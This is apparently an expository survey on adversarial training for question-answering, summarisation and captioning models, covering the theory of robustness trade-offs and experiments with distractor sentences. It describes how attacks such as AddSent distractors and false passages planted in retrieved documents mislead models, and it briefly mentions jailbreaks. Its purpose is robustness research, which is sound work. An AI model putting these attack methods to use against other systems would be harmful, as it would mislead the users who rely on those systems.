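# Adversarial training aimed at the specific failures of summarisation, image captioning and question-answering models

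## The three tasks, their typical failures, and how adversarial training works

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models more reliable by training them on adversarial examples, each paired with the correct output. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or written so that the model gets it wrong, although a careful person would not. The method comes from image classification, where the alteration is usually a faint pattern of noise spread over the pixels. Models that answer questions, summarise documents or describe pictures have weaknesses of their own, many of which have little to do with noise. For example, a question-answering model can go wrong because of one misleading sentence near the right answer. Researchers have studied whether building training examples from such known weaknesses helps, and what drawbacks it has, but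 mostly for one task at a time.

### What the tasks ask for

In question answering from a text, a model receives a passage and a question and returns an answer. Much of this research uses SQuAD, a Stanford benchmark for which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer appears word for word in the passage. For example, one passage describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity".

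Abstractive summarisation means writing a shorter version of a document in new words rather than copying its key sentences. Given a BBC article about a Conservative politician who had won his party's vote to run for mayor, one model wrote "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election." Image captioning means describing a picture in a sentence, such as "A woman is talking on a cell phone." Visual question answering means answering a question about a picture. Given a photograph of an unripe banana and the question "What colour is the banana?", the model should answer "green".

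Each task used to have its own specialised models. General language models, and vision-language models that accept images as well as text, now perform all three tasks from written instructions. Yigit and Amasyali's survey *From text to multimodal* (2024) describes large language models that developers fine-tune or prompt for question answering. However, many of the controlled experiments on adversarial training used the older specialised models, and it is not obvious how far their results apply to the general ones.

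### How each task goes wrong

| Task | Typical failure | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Picks a look-alike answer | Takes a name from a sentence about a different game |
| Question answering | Trusts a bad passage | Repeats a false statement planted in the text |
| Summarisation | Invents or distorts facts, sometimes only after a rewording of the source | Dates an event to 2021 when the source has 2019 |
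| Summarisation | Over-uses the opening | Leaves out a key fact that comes late in the document |
| Captioning | Names absent objects | Adds a bench to a picture without one |
| Captioning | Follows altered pixels | Describes a different scene after a barely visible change |
| Visual question answering | Answers from the wording and ignores the image | "Yellow" for the green banana |

Jia and Liang (2017) demonstrated the look-alike failure in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They took a passage about John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and appended a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model answered Elway before the change and Dean after it. An added sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it is called a distractor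 sentence. Across sixteen published models, distractors cut the average F1, a word-overlap score out of 100, from 75.4 to 36.4. The first figure is clean performance, the score on unaltered inputs, and the second is robust performance, the score under a stated attack.

Jia and Liang also tested people with the distractors. Crowdworkers' scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but the attack keeps the worst result from up to five distractors per question, so it also counts ordinary human mistakes. With one randomly chosen distractor, people scored 89.2. Models' scores without distractors did not reveal the problem and kept rising. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best SQuAD score passed the human score of 91.22 in September 2018.

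Trusting a bad passage is a different fault. Many working systems retrieve documents and then answer from them. If someone has planted a false answer to the question in a retrieved document, careful reading of that one passage won't help.

Jia and Liang drew a distinction that matters for training. Noise on an image exploits oversensitivity, where the model's output changes even though the meaning has not. A distractor exploits overstability, where the model fails to tell a sentence with the right meaning from one that only looks similar. Their example is a pair of sentences, one about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881, that share most of their words but report different events. Teaching a model to keep its output steady under small changes is a sensible remedy for oversensitivity, but it is much less clear that this helps a model whose output is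 already too steady.

The central notion for summaries is faithfulness, the degree to which a summary states only what its source supports. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) separates output that contradicts the source from output that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Its example of a contradiction is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source gives 2019. Unverifiable content can be true, so faithfulness is stricter than factual accuracy. Such content was seldom true, however, in the systems examined in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). Three trained annotators judged each of the summaries generated for 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained unsupported material, and over 90% of the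 unverifiable additions were wrong.

The problem comes partly from the training data. The journalists' one-line summaries in that dataset often contain true details that the article lacks, such as the year of the election, and a model that imitates them learns to add details. The 70% is not an estimate for today's systems, because the models are old and the dataset is unusually hard. Models also learn from the data to rely on the opening, because news stories put the main facts first and so this works well in training. Position in the article is then a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the right output in the training data but not in general.

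Captioning models take shortcuts too. They sometimes name an object that is not in the picture, which is called object hallucination. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found it in between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on a standard test set, depending on the model. One caption reads "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the picture has no fork. To find the source of the error, they trained an image-only model, which predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, and a text-only model, which predicted "fork" as the most likely last word. The fork therefore probably came from the preceding words and not from the photograph. The banana example in the table above shows the same weakness in visual question answering. Most bananas in the training questions are yellow, so a model can guess the answer from the question alone.

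### What the scores measure

Two scores dominate question answering, and both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the accepted answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". Exact match is zero. Both returned words are correct, so precision is 1, but the accepted answer has four words without "the", so recall is 0.5. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that people reached 77.0% exact match against each other on the test set but 86.8% F1, mostly because of harmless differences like this one.

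ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures overlap with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. BLEU comes from machine translation but is also used for captions. It measures how many of the output's word sequences occur in the human references, and it penalises output that is too short. CIDEr, which was made for captions, compares a caption with several human ones and gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the whole collection, so "a fire hydrant" counts for more than "there is a".

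These metrics compare the output's wording with that of a reference text, not with the source document or the image. If the reference is "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019," the false summary "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021" shares seven of its eight words and gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.88. The true summary "American regulators cleared their first Ebola vaccine in 2019" gets 0.59. A fall in word overlap therefore does not prove that a summary has become false. This matters especially when an attack rewords the source, because a model that picks up the new wording will lose ROUGE points even if all its facts are right. Nor does a steady score prove that a summary is true. Maynez and colleagues printed one that scores 45.7 on ROUGE-1 even though it gives the new mayor of London as "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith."

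Comparisons with human judgement support this. On the BBC data, *FEQA* (2020) found no significant correlation between a summary's ROUGE score against the reference and its faithfulness, and *FFCI* (2020) found a correlation of 0.199 for ROUGE-1, where 1 would be perfect agreement. CIDEr has a similar flaw. In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a caption mentioning a bench that isn't in the picture scores 0.87, while a correct caption of the same picture scores 0.54. Training one captioning model to maximise CIDEr directly raised its score from 107.6 to 117.2 (papers often multiply CIDEr by 100), but it also raised the share of captions mentioning an absent object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

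Hence the more specialised scores. CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, checks the objects in a caption against human labels and human captions of the same image. It has two forms:

- per object: the number of absent objects mentioned, divided by all objects mentioned;
- per sentence: the number of captions with at least one absent object, divided by all captions.

The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, one of which is not in the image, so its CHAIR score is 0.33 per object and 1 per sentence. Lower scores are better. CHAIR covers 80 kinds of object and does not detect wrong colours, numbers or actions.

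Automatic scores such as FactCC and QuestEval estimate how faithful a summary is to its source. FactCC is a classifier trained on small artificial edits to text, and *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) recommends it for errors such as swapped names. QuestEval generates questions from the source and from the summary, has a question-answering model answer each from the other text, and compares the answers. Such scores have a mixed record. *FFCI* cites a correlation of only 0.07 between FactCC and human judgement on the BBC data. For scores based on question answering, it lists 0.044 for an early version, whereas *FEQA* found that its own version tracked human judgement better than any other score it tried. Much seems to depend on the implementation. Entailment, a test of whether the source logically implies the summary, reached 0.431 in the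 FFCI comparison, which is better but still far from close agreement with human judgement. FactCC can also mislead when used to evaluate adversarial training. If developers train a summariser on swapped names and then score it with a classifier trained on the same edit, a good result may show little more than familiarity with that edit.

### The training procedure

The standard mathematical form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

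$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct output. The pairs are drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, written $(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ grows as the model's output gets further from $y$. The attacker chooses the alteration $\delta$ from the allowed set $S$. The inner maximisation finds the alteration that increases the loss most, and the outer minimisation finds the parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average.

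In practice the two parts alternate:

1. Take a training example and start from a random point within the allowed set.
2. Compute how the loss would change if each input value rose or fell slightly. Move every value a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result leaves the allowed set, bring it back to the nearest allowed point. Repeat several times.
3. Update $\theta$ so as to lower the loss on the altered input, with the original $y$ as the target.
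4. Go on to the next examples, and attack the updated model afresh.

The inner search in step 2 is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps per image. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a stronger, twenty-step attack. (Training of this kind usually costs some clean performance.)

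The formula is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the loss is small for every $\delta$ in $S$, no allowed attack can succeed. But PGD only approximates the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on individual images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, which is good evidence, though not proof, that no much worse alteration is easy to find. The guarantee also covers only alterations in $S$, so training a network against faint noise doesn't guarantee that it will withstand rotated images, let alone distractor sentences.

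An earlier method, which needs less computation, takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every pixel once by a fixed amount in the harmful direction, the "fast gradient sign method", and trained on an equal blend of the clean loss and the loss on the altered image. On handwritten digits, the error rate under this attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, the error stayed at 86.2% or above. Random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with a single step can overfit to the narrow range of examples it produces and stay defenceless against PGD. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, later made single-step training work by starting from a random point,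 and reached 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR10 after six minutes of training. They too describe a "catastrophic overfitting", which may have caused earlier attempts to fail.

The simpler variant has no loop. Developers generate adversarial examples once, by rule or by attacking a finished model, pair each with the right output, mix them into the ordinary data and train as usual. The main setting is the adversarial share, the percentage of the training data that is adversarial. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) uses this method. Its procedure alters the names and adjectives in a question, invents a fake answer of the right type (such as Chicago in place of Prague), and combines the altered question and fake answer into a distractor sentence. It varies the fake answers and the distractor's position in the passage, because a model trained with the distractor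 always in the same place would learn to ignore that place.

This variant is often the only convenient one for text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount, such as by moving "Prague" three per cent of the way towards "Chicago". Changing one word may also change the correct answer, in which case $y$ has to change as well. The drawback of this variant is that the examples become less effective against the model as it learns. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts the practice with the min-max form and notes that it gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

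### Generic and targeted examples, and the terms of an attack

Kinds of adversarial training differ mostly in their choice of $S$. A generic perturbation is a small change chosen without regard to the task, such as bounded noise on pixels or on word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words inside a model). It need not be random. PGD uses the worst noise its search can find for a given model, but the search runs the same way whether the model classifies digits or writes captions. Targeted adversarial training builds its examples from a known weakness of the task, using distractors for question answering and reworded sources for summarisation. Security papers use "targeted" in an unrelated sense. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a targeted attack steers the model towards a particular wrong output, as opposed to any wrong output.

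An early result hints that the choice matters. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained question-answering models on generic, gradient-based perturbations and tested them on Jia and Liang's distractors. Scores improved on both clean data and the distractors, but the paper attributes the gain on the distractors largely to the better clean performance and concludes that the method "is not designed for defending against" such examples.

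The standard measure of the size of a generic image perturbation is epsilon ($\varepsilon$), the most any single pixel value may change. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Wong and Rice use 8/255 for CIFAR10 and 2/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. A robustness figure means very little without its $\varepsilon$. Text has no agreed counterpart, so researchers count replaced words or added sentences, which makes attacks on different tasks hard to compare.

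The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, or build examples on another model and hope they also fool the target. Mądry's CIFAR10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under the white-box attack, 64.2% when the examples came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy without adversarial training. Jia and Liang's weaker attack adds one distractor at random and needs no access to the model. Their full version queries the model to find the distractor that does the most damage.

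Li's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Technology Sydney, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Generative Models*, attacks models for all three tasks to expose their weaknesses and learn how to make them more robust. The summarisation attack ranks a document's sentences by their influence on the summary and paraphrases the top few. The captioning attack finds the pixels to which a model gives most weight and searches by trial and error for damaging values. The question-answering attack replaces influential words with synonyms. Li presents the last two as black-box attacks, and measures much of the damage to summaries and captions by falls in ROUGE and BLEU, which have the weakness described above.

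Li retrained models on adversarial examples for each task, but as a supplement to the attacks. In the thesis, Li lists adversarial training tailored to the vulnerabilities of summarisation, captioning and question-answering models as future work, along with attacks on large language models. Evidence on whether it would succeed has to come from separate research on reading comprehension, summarisation and vision-language models, which rarely uses the same models, attacks or metrics.

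## What theory predicts about targeted and generic training

The min-max objective keeps the correct output $y$ fixed, so a model that does well on it has learned to ignore every alteration in the set $S$. This reduces oversensitivity if $S$ contains only changes that preserve meaning, such as swapping a word for a synonym. To reduce overstability, the training data must include pairs of inputs that look alike but have different correct outputs.

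Distractor sentences are an intermediate case. Adding one doesn't change the correct answer, so the objective applies without modification. But to keep giving that answer, the model has to distinguish the distractor from the sentence that contains the answer, so this training should make it more discriminating unless it learns a shortcut.

### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known argument that robustness reduces accuracy. In its artificial task, a classifier predicts a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier receives one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are mostly noise. For example, there could be 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a variance of 1.

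A single weak feature is nearly useless, since its sign matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is another matter. Its mean is still 0.03 times the label, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so the mean lies three standard deviations from zero:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.03}{0.01}\right) = \Phi(3) = 99.87\%$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, they can move the average for a label of +1 from around 0.03 to around −0.03, and the classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attacker.

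Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be highly accurate on both clean inputs and inputs altered by this attack. If a classifier makes errors on a share $\delta$ of clean inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 19% under attack. The 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05, the ratio of clean inputs where the strong feature is right to those where it is wrong. A very accurate classifier has to rely on the weak features in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. The attacker makes the other 95% look exactly like those exceptions, so a classifier that handles the exceptions well gets the attacked inputs wrong.

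The proof assumes that the strong feature is imperfect and that the attacker can shift all the weak features at once by twice their mean. More data would not help, because the limit holds even for a classifier that knows the exact probabilities. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they built a task for which no classifier is both robust and very accurate. The example proves that such a conflict can exist, but does not establish whether real tasks resemble it.

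### What targeting saves, and what it risks

The attacker in the example shifts every feature. Suppose instead that the attacker can shift only half of the weak features, and that the defender knows which half. The figures below are new calculations for the same task and do not come from Tsipras and colleagues' paper.

| Classifier uses | No attack | Attack on the expected half | Attack on the other half |
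|---|---|---|---|
| All weak features | 99.87% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Weak features in the other half | 98.3% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| The other half plus the strong feature, optimally weighted | 99.4% | 99.4% | 7.3% |

Averaging 5,000 features gives a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the mean lies 2.12 standard deviations from zero and the classifier is right 98.3% of the time. Targeting therefore lowers clean accuracy by about 1.6 points, compared with 4.9 for using the strong feature alone. Adding the strong feature reduces the loss to about half a point. But if the attacker switches to the other half of the features, accuracy falls to 1.7%, or 7.3% with the strong feature. Both are far below the undefended classifier's 50%, because the targeted classifier relies almost entirely on the features now under attack.

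In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) worked out a more general version for linear classifiers with many features, in which the trainer chooses how strongly to protect each group of features. Strong enough training neutralises an attack that mainly affects features unrelated to the label, without lowering clean accuracy. But if the attack affects features that help to predict the label, protecting them lowers clean accuracy, so developers have to search for the best training strength.

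Targeted training should reduce accuracy on clean inputs very little when the weakness it addresses is irrelevant to the task. A distractor sentence is irrelevant as a whole, but it works by sharing words with the question, and shared words are a good clue to where the answer is. Training against distractors will therefore probably reduce clean accuracy somewhat. Tanner and colleagues also found that protecting all features equally works well, since the attack does most damage to the fragile features and uniform training protects those most. This is a reason to use generic training when nobody knows what the attacker will do.

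Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on the kind of change the attacker makes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, added a second attacker to the task of Tsipras and colleagues. This attacker's changes can total at most 2 across all features. It can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the average of 10,000 weak features by only 0.0002, so the strong feature, which was the safe choice before, is now vulnerable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can do better than chance on average over the two attacks. The conflict was milder on real images, where training one network against several kinds of attack usually added 5–10% error compared with training a separate network for each.

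Some evidence suggests that the conflict is lopsided. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares 21 attacks on CIFAR10 images. Training on bounded pixel noise helped against most "semantic" attacks, which resemble natural corruptions of a picture, whereas training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to noise. This is weaker support for generic training than it appears, because the comparison started from a network that already resisted pixel noise, and further training on anything else could reduce that robustness.

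### Oversensitivity against overstability

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a defence against oversensitivity can cause overstability. For any input, some smallest change alters the correct label. If developers train a model to resist only changes smaller than this, larger harmless changes can still fool it, but if they train it to resist larger changes, it will ignore some that matter.

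The dilemma would disappear if the measure of size ranked every harmless change as smaller than every meaningful one. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the task, because anyone who had one could classify a new input by finding the nearest labelled example. In text, for example, the number of words changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing "2019" with "2021" in a source changes one word and makes its old summary false, while a thorough paraphrase changes nearly every word and leaves the summary true.

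Their experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They altered images within the usual limits for adversarial noise and asked people to read the results. One "3" became a "5" after a change to 20 pixels. They then tested networks on the images that people read as a different digit after the change. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of these images, and a network trained against changes of that size agreed on none. The sample was small because only about a fifth of the automatically altered images changed people's reading. Another network had a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy under changes of up to 0.4. On 50 images that one researcher altered by hand within that limit, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original labels still applied.

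Ordinary test scores do not reveal this problem because MNIST digits are centred and straightened. Ambiguous shapes between a 3 and a 5 hardly occur, so a network that ignores too much can still score well. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

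Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found a similar effect in language models. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One attack replaced words with synonyms, which should leave the verdict alone, and the other replaced a single word with its antonym, which should usually change it. These are the results for BERT, an early language model:

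| Training | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 84.0% |
| Random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 10.6% | 63.3% | 83.8% |
| Conventional adversarial training (A2T) | 21.7% | 56.5% | 84.4% |
| Synonyms and antonyms together | 25.7% | 34.3% | 84.7% |

The synonym swaps made antonym attacks more successful, as the theory predicts. The rise was larger, at 11 points, for RoBERTa, a related model. An antonym does not always change the right verdict, so some of the "successes" are correct answers, but this affects every row.

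The A2T row suggests that the conflict doesn't always arise, since this milder method gave a fair amount of protection against synonyms and barely changed the antonym figure. In the last row, which is more interesting for targeted training, Chen and colleagues trained the model to represent a sentence much like its synonym version and unlike its antonym version. This reduced both weaknesses compared with ordinary training, although it protected much less against synonyms than SAFER did. The equivalent for summarisation would be to train on a mix of reworded sources, which keep their summary, and sources in which a fact has changed, with the summary changed to match.

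### Is the clean cost inevitable?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent. They measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. In CIFAR10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, while the usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. With classes this far apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is both accurate and immune to the attack. They attribute the trade-off to the training methods, in particular because robust networks do much better on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improved both clean and robust accuracy for two of the methods.

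This shows that a good classifier exists for those images, but not that training will find it. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed that such a classifier might exist, and suggested that networks might still rely on fragile features. The wide gaps may also be partly due to tidy data, which is the explanation Tramèr and colleagues give for MNIST. The argument does not carry over to text, because two documents can differ by one word and need different summaries.

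*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a different objection, that the attacker in Tsipras and colleagues' task does not produce proper adversarial examples. After the shift, every weak feature looks typical of the opposite label, so it is unclear whether a careful observer would still give the original label. If not, a classifier that keeps the original label is overstable. The label in the task stays the same by stipulation, but with real text someone has to check that it does.

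Tsipras and colleagues found that, on real images, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training images were scarce but reduced it when they were plentiful. In Tanner and colleagues' model, the loss of clean accuracy disappears with enough data if all features are of one type, but so does the benefit of adversarial training. If there are several types of feature, both the loss and the benefit remain even with enough data.

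Larger adversarial pretraining looks more promising. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training throughout CLIP's pretraining on web-scale data. CLIP is a model that matches images with captions. The method uses adversarial training again when a language model learns to follow instructions about images. The paper reports better robustness "at little-to-no cost in clean data performance". Earlier robust versions of CLIP had a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet after pretraining, so part of their loss of performance on clean data may have come from adding the defence late and on narrow data.

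### From classifiers to models that write text

The theory above is about classifiers, mostly with features fixed in advance. A summariser writes a sequence of words in which each choice affects the next, many different summaries are acceptable, and a summary can be partly faithful, so an attacker has no single label to flip. Neural networks also learn their own features. In the worked example, the only defence is to rely less on the weak features, but a reading model might learn a better feature, such as who did what to whom, and improve on both clean and altered inputs. The losses of 1.6 and 4.9 points are therefore illustrative and do not predict how much any real system would lose.

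Recent theory has moved to transformers, the networks behind current language models, and to in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without further training. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) analyses simplified transformers trained adversarially on many two-class tasks. Given enough tasks and enough clean examples in the prompt, a deep enough model approaches the lowest error any classifier could reach under attack, even on new tasks. Ordinary training generally falls short of this, however much data there is.

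The loss of clean accuracy persists in Kumano's model even with unlimited data. In his tests on photographs from Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. The theory assumes that new tasks share their statistical structure with the training tasks and that the attack is always the same kind of bounded noise. The result therefore does not show how such a model would handle a held-out attack, meaning a kind absent from training.

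Other work alters the examples in the prompt, which is closer to planting a false passage. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) trained small transformers adversarially on such prompts and found that this made them harder to mislead. Longer prompts helped against a fixed number of altered examples but not against a fixed proportion. If the same held for systems that answer from retrieved documents, retrieving more documents would help only if the attacker could not also plant more.

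Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why training with noise on word embeddings helps language models withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get harmful answers out of a model), even though jailbreaks change the words themselves. For a simplified transformer, they prove an upper limit on the error when the prompt is attacked, and this limit falls as the training noise gets larger. The result is encouraging for generic training, given that embedding noise had offered little specific protection against distractors in reading comprehension. But their transformer solves linear regression problems and outputs a single number. A model can also respond safely to a jailbreak by refusing, whereas a summariser still has to work out what its source says.

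## Controlled experiments in question answering: distractor sentences and unreliable passages

In theory, a model trained on distractors could become more discriminating or just learn a shortcut. In the first experiment, it learned a shortcut because the distractors had obvious giveaways. Later researchers tried to remove the giveaways and got good results on the tests they chose. Since 2023, some have applied the same idea to the passages that search engines return.

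### How AddSent builds a distractor

AddSent is the procedure behind Jia and Liang's distractors. One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Change the question's meaning. Antonyms replace nouns and adjectives, and similar names and numbers replace the original ones. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
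2. Invent an answer of the same type as the real one. A fixed list holds one fake answer for each of 26 types, such as "Jeff Dean" for a person. Here it supplies "Central Park".
3. Turn both into a statement with the help of about 50 hand-written grammar rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Correct the statement. Five crowdworkers each edit it, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the real answer.
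5. Append a surviving version to the paragraph.

Step 1 is meant to stop the distractor from becoming a second correct answer, and it mostly works. Jia and Liang checked 100 model failures by hand and found only one distractor that could pass as an answer, because the procedure had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". When adding a distractor turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the distractor 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

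The questions that models still answered correctly suggest that the models were matching words. In 41.5% of one model's successes, the question shared a four-word sequence with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of its failures. Models were also more likely to answer short questions correctly, because changing one word of a short question changes much of it and leaves the distractor less similar to the question.

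### Why retraining on AddSent failed

Jia and Liang then retrained BiDAF, a question-answering network from 2016. Hiring crowdworkers for a whole training set was too expensive, so the researchers ran only the first three steps of AddSent and trained on the altered and original paragraphs together. About half the training data was therefore adversarial. F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while clean F1 fell only from 75.8 to 75.1.

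Most of this improvement disappeared when the attack changed slightly. A variant called AddSentMod puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers ("Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean"). The retrained model scored 39.2 on this variant, only slightly above the 34.3 of a model without adversarial training. Jia and Liang concluded that the retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

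A paragraph of five sentences shows where the position shortcut comes from. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be in any of them. These are the chances that each sentence holds the answer:

| Paragraph | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | – |
| Distractor at the end | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Distractor at a random place | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

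If the distractor always comes at the end of an altered paragraph, a model can learn to ignore the last sentence because it never contains the answer. Placing the distractor at random prevents the model from using position to identify it.

The training set also contains the original paragraphs, where the last sentence holds the answer one time in five. If the sentence with the answer always resembles the question, then in a set of 50 original and 50 altered paragraphs, the last sentence resembles the question in 60. It holds the answer in 10 of these and is the distractor in the other 50. A model that rejects a last sentence because it resembles the question is therefore right five times out of six.

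BiDAF probably learned something subtler than never answering from the last sentence, since that would have lowered its score on ordinary paragraphs by much more than 0.7 points. One rule that would fit the scores is to choose the earlier sentence when two match the question. Ordinary paragraphs seldom contain a second match, so the rule would barely lower the score on them. It would avoid every appended distractor but fail when the distractor comes first. Jia and Liang didn't test for this rule, but if a shortcut can have so little effect on ordinary paragraphs, a good score on them is no evidence that the model hasn't learned one.

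### Varying the position and the fake answers

Yicheng Wang and Mohit Bansal tried to remove both giveaways in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. Their version, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place and draws the fake answer from all the SQuAD training answers of the right type, such as cities. Adversarial examples made up 20% of the training data. Their model was BiDAF with two additions: self-attention, which relates the words of a passage to each other, and ELMo, which gives a word different vectors in different contexts. In January 2018 it was the third-best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard, but it predates BERT and today's language models.

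The table gives F1 for three training sets. AddSentPrepend and AddSentRandom change only the distractor's position.

| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent (end) | AddSentPrepend (start) | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod (start, new fake answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

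The middle row shows Jia and Liang's failure in a stronger model and separates its two causes. Moving the distractor to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and new fake answers lowered it by another 5.1, so position was the main shortcut. Training with AddSentDiverse instead of AddSent lowered the score on the original attack by 2.6 points but raised it on AddSentMod by 30.2.

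Wang and Bansal then varied the position of the distractors in training. A model trained only with distractors at the start scored 79.8 when they came at the start and 60.2 when they came at the end. Training with distractors always in the middle worked almost as well as random placement, scoring 74.7 when they came at the end and 74.3 when they came at the start, probably because the middle of a paragraph is harder for a model to recognise than its first or last sentence. Keeping the fixed list of fake answers lowered the score on AddSentMod by about 3.4 points.

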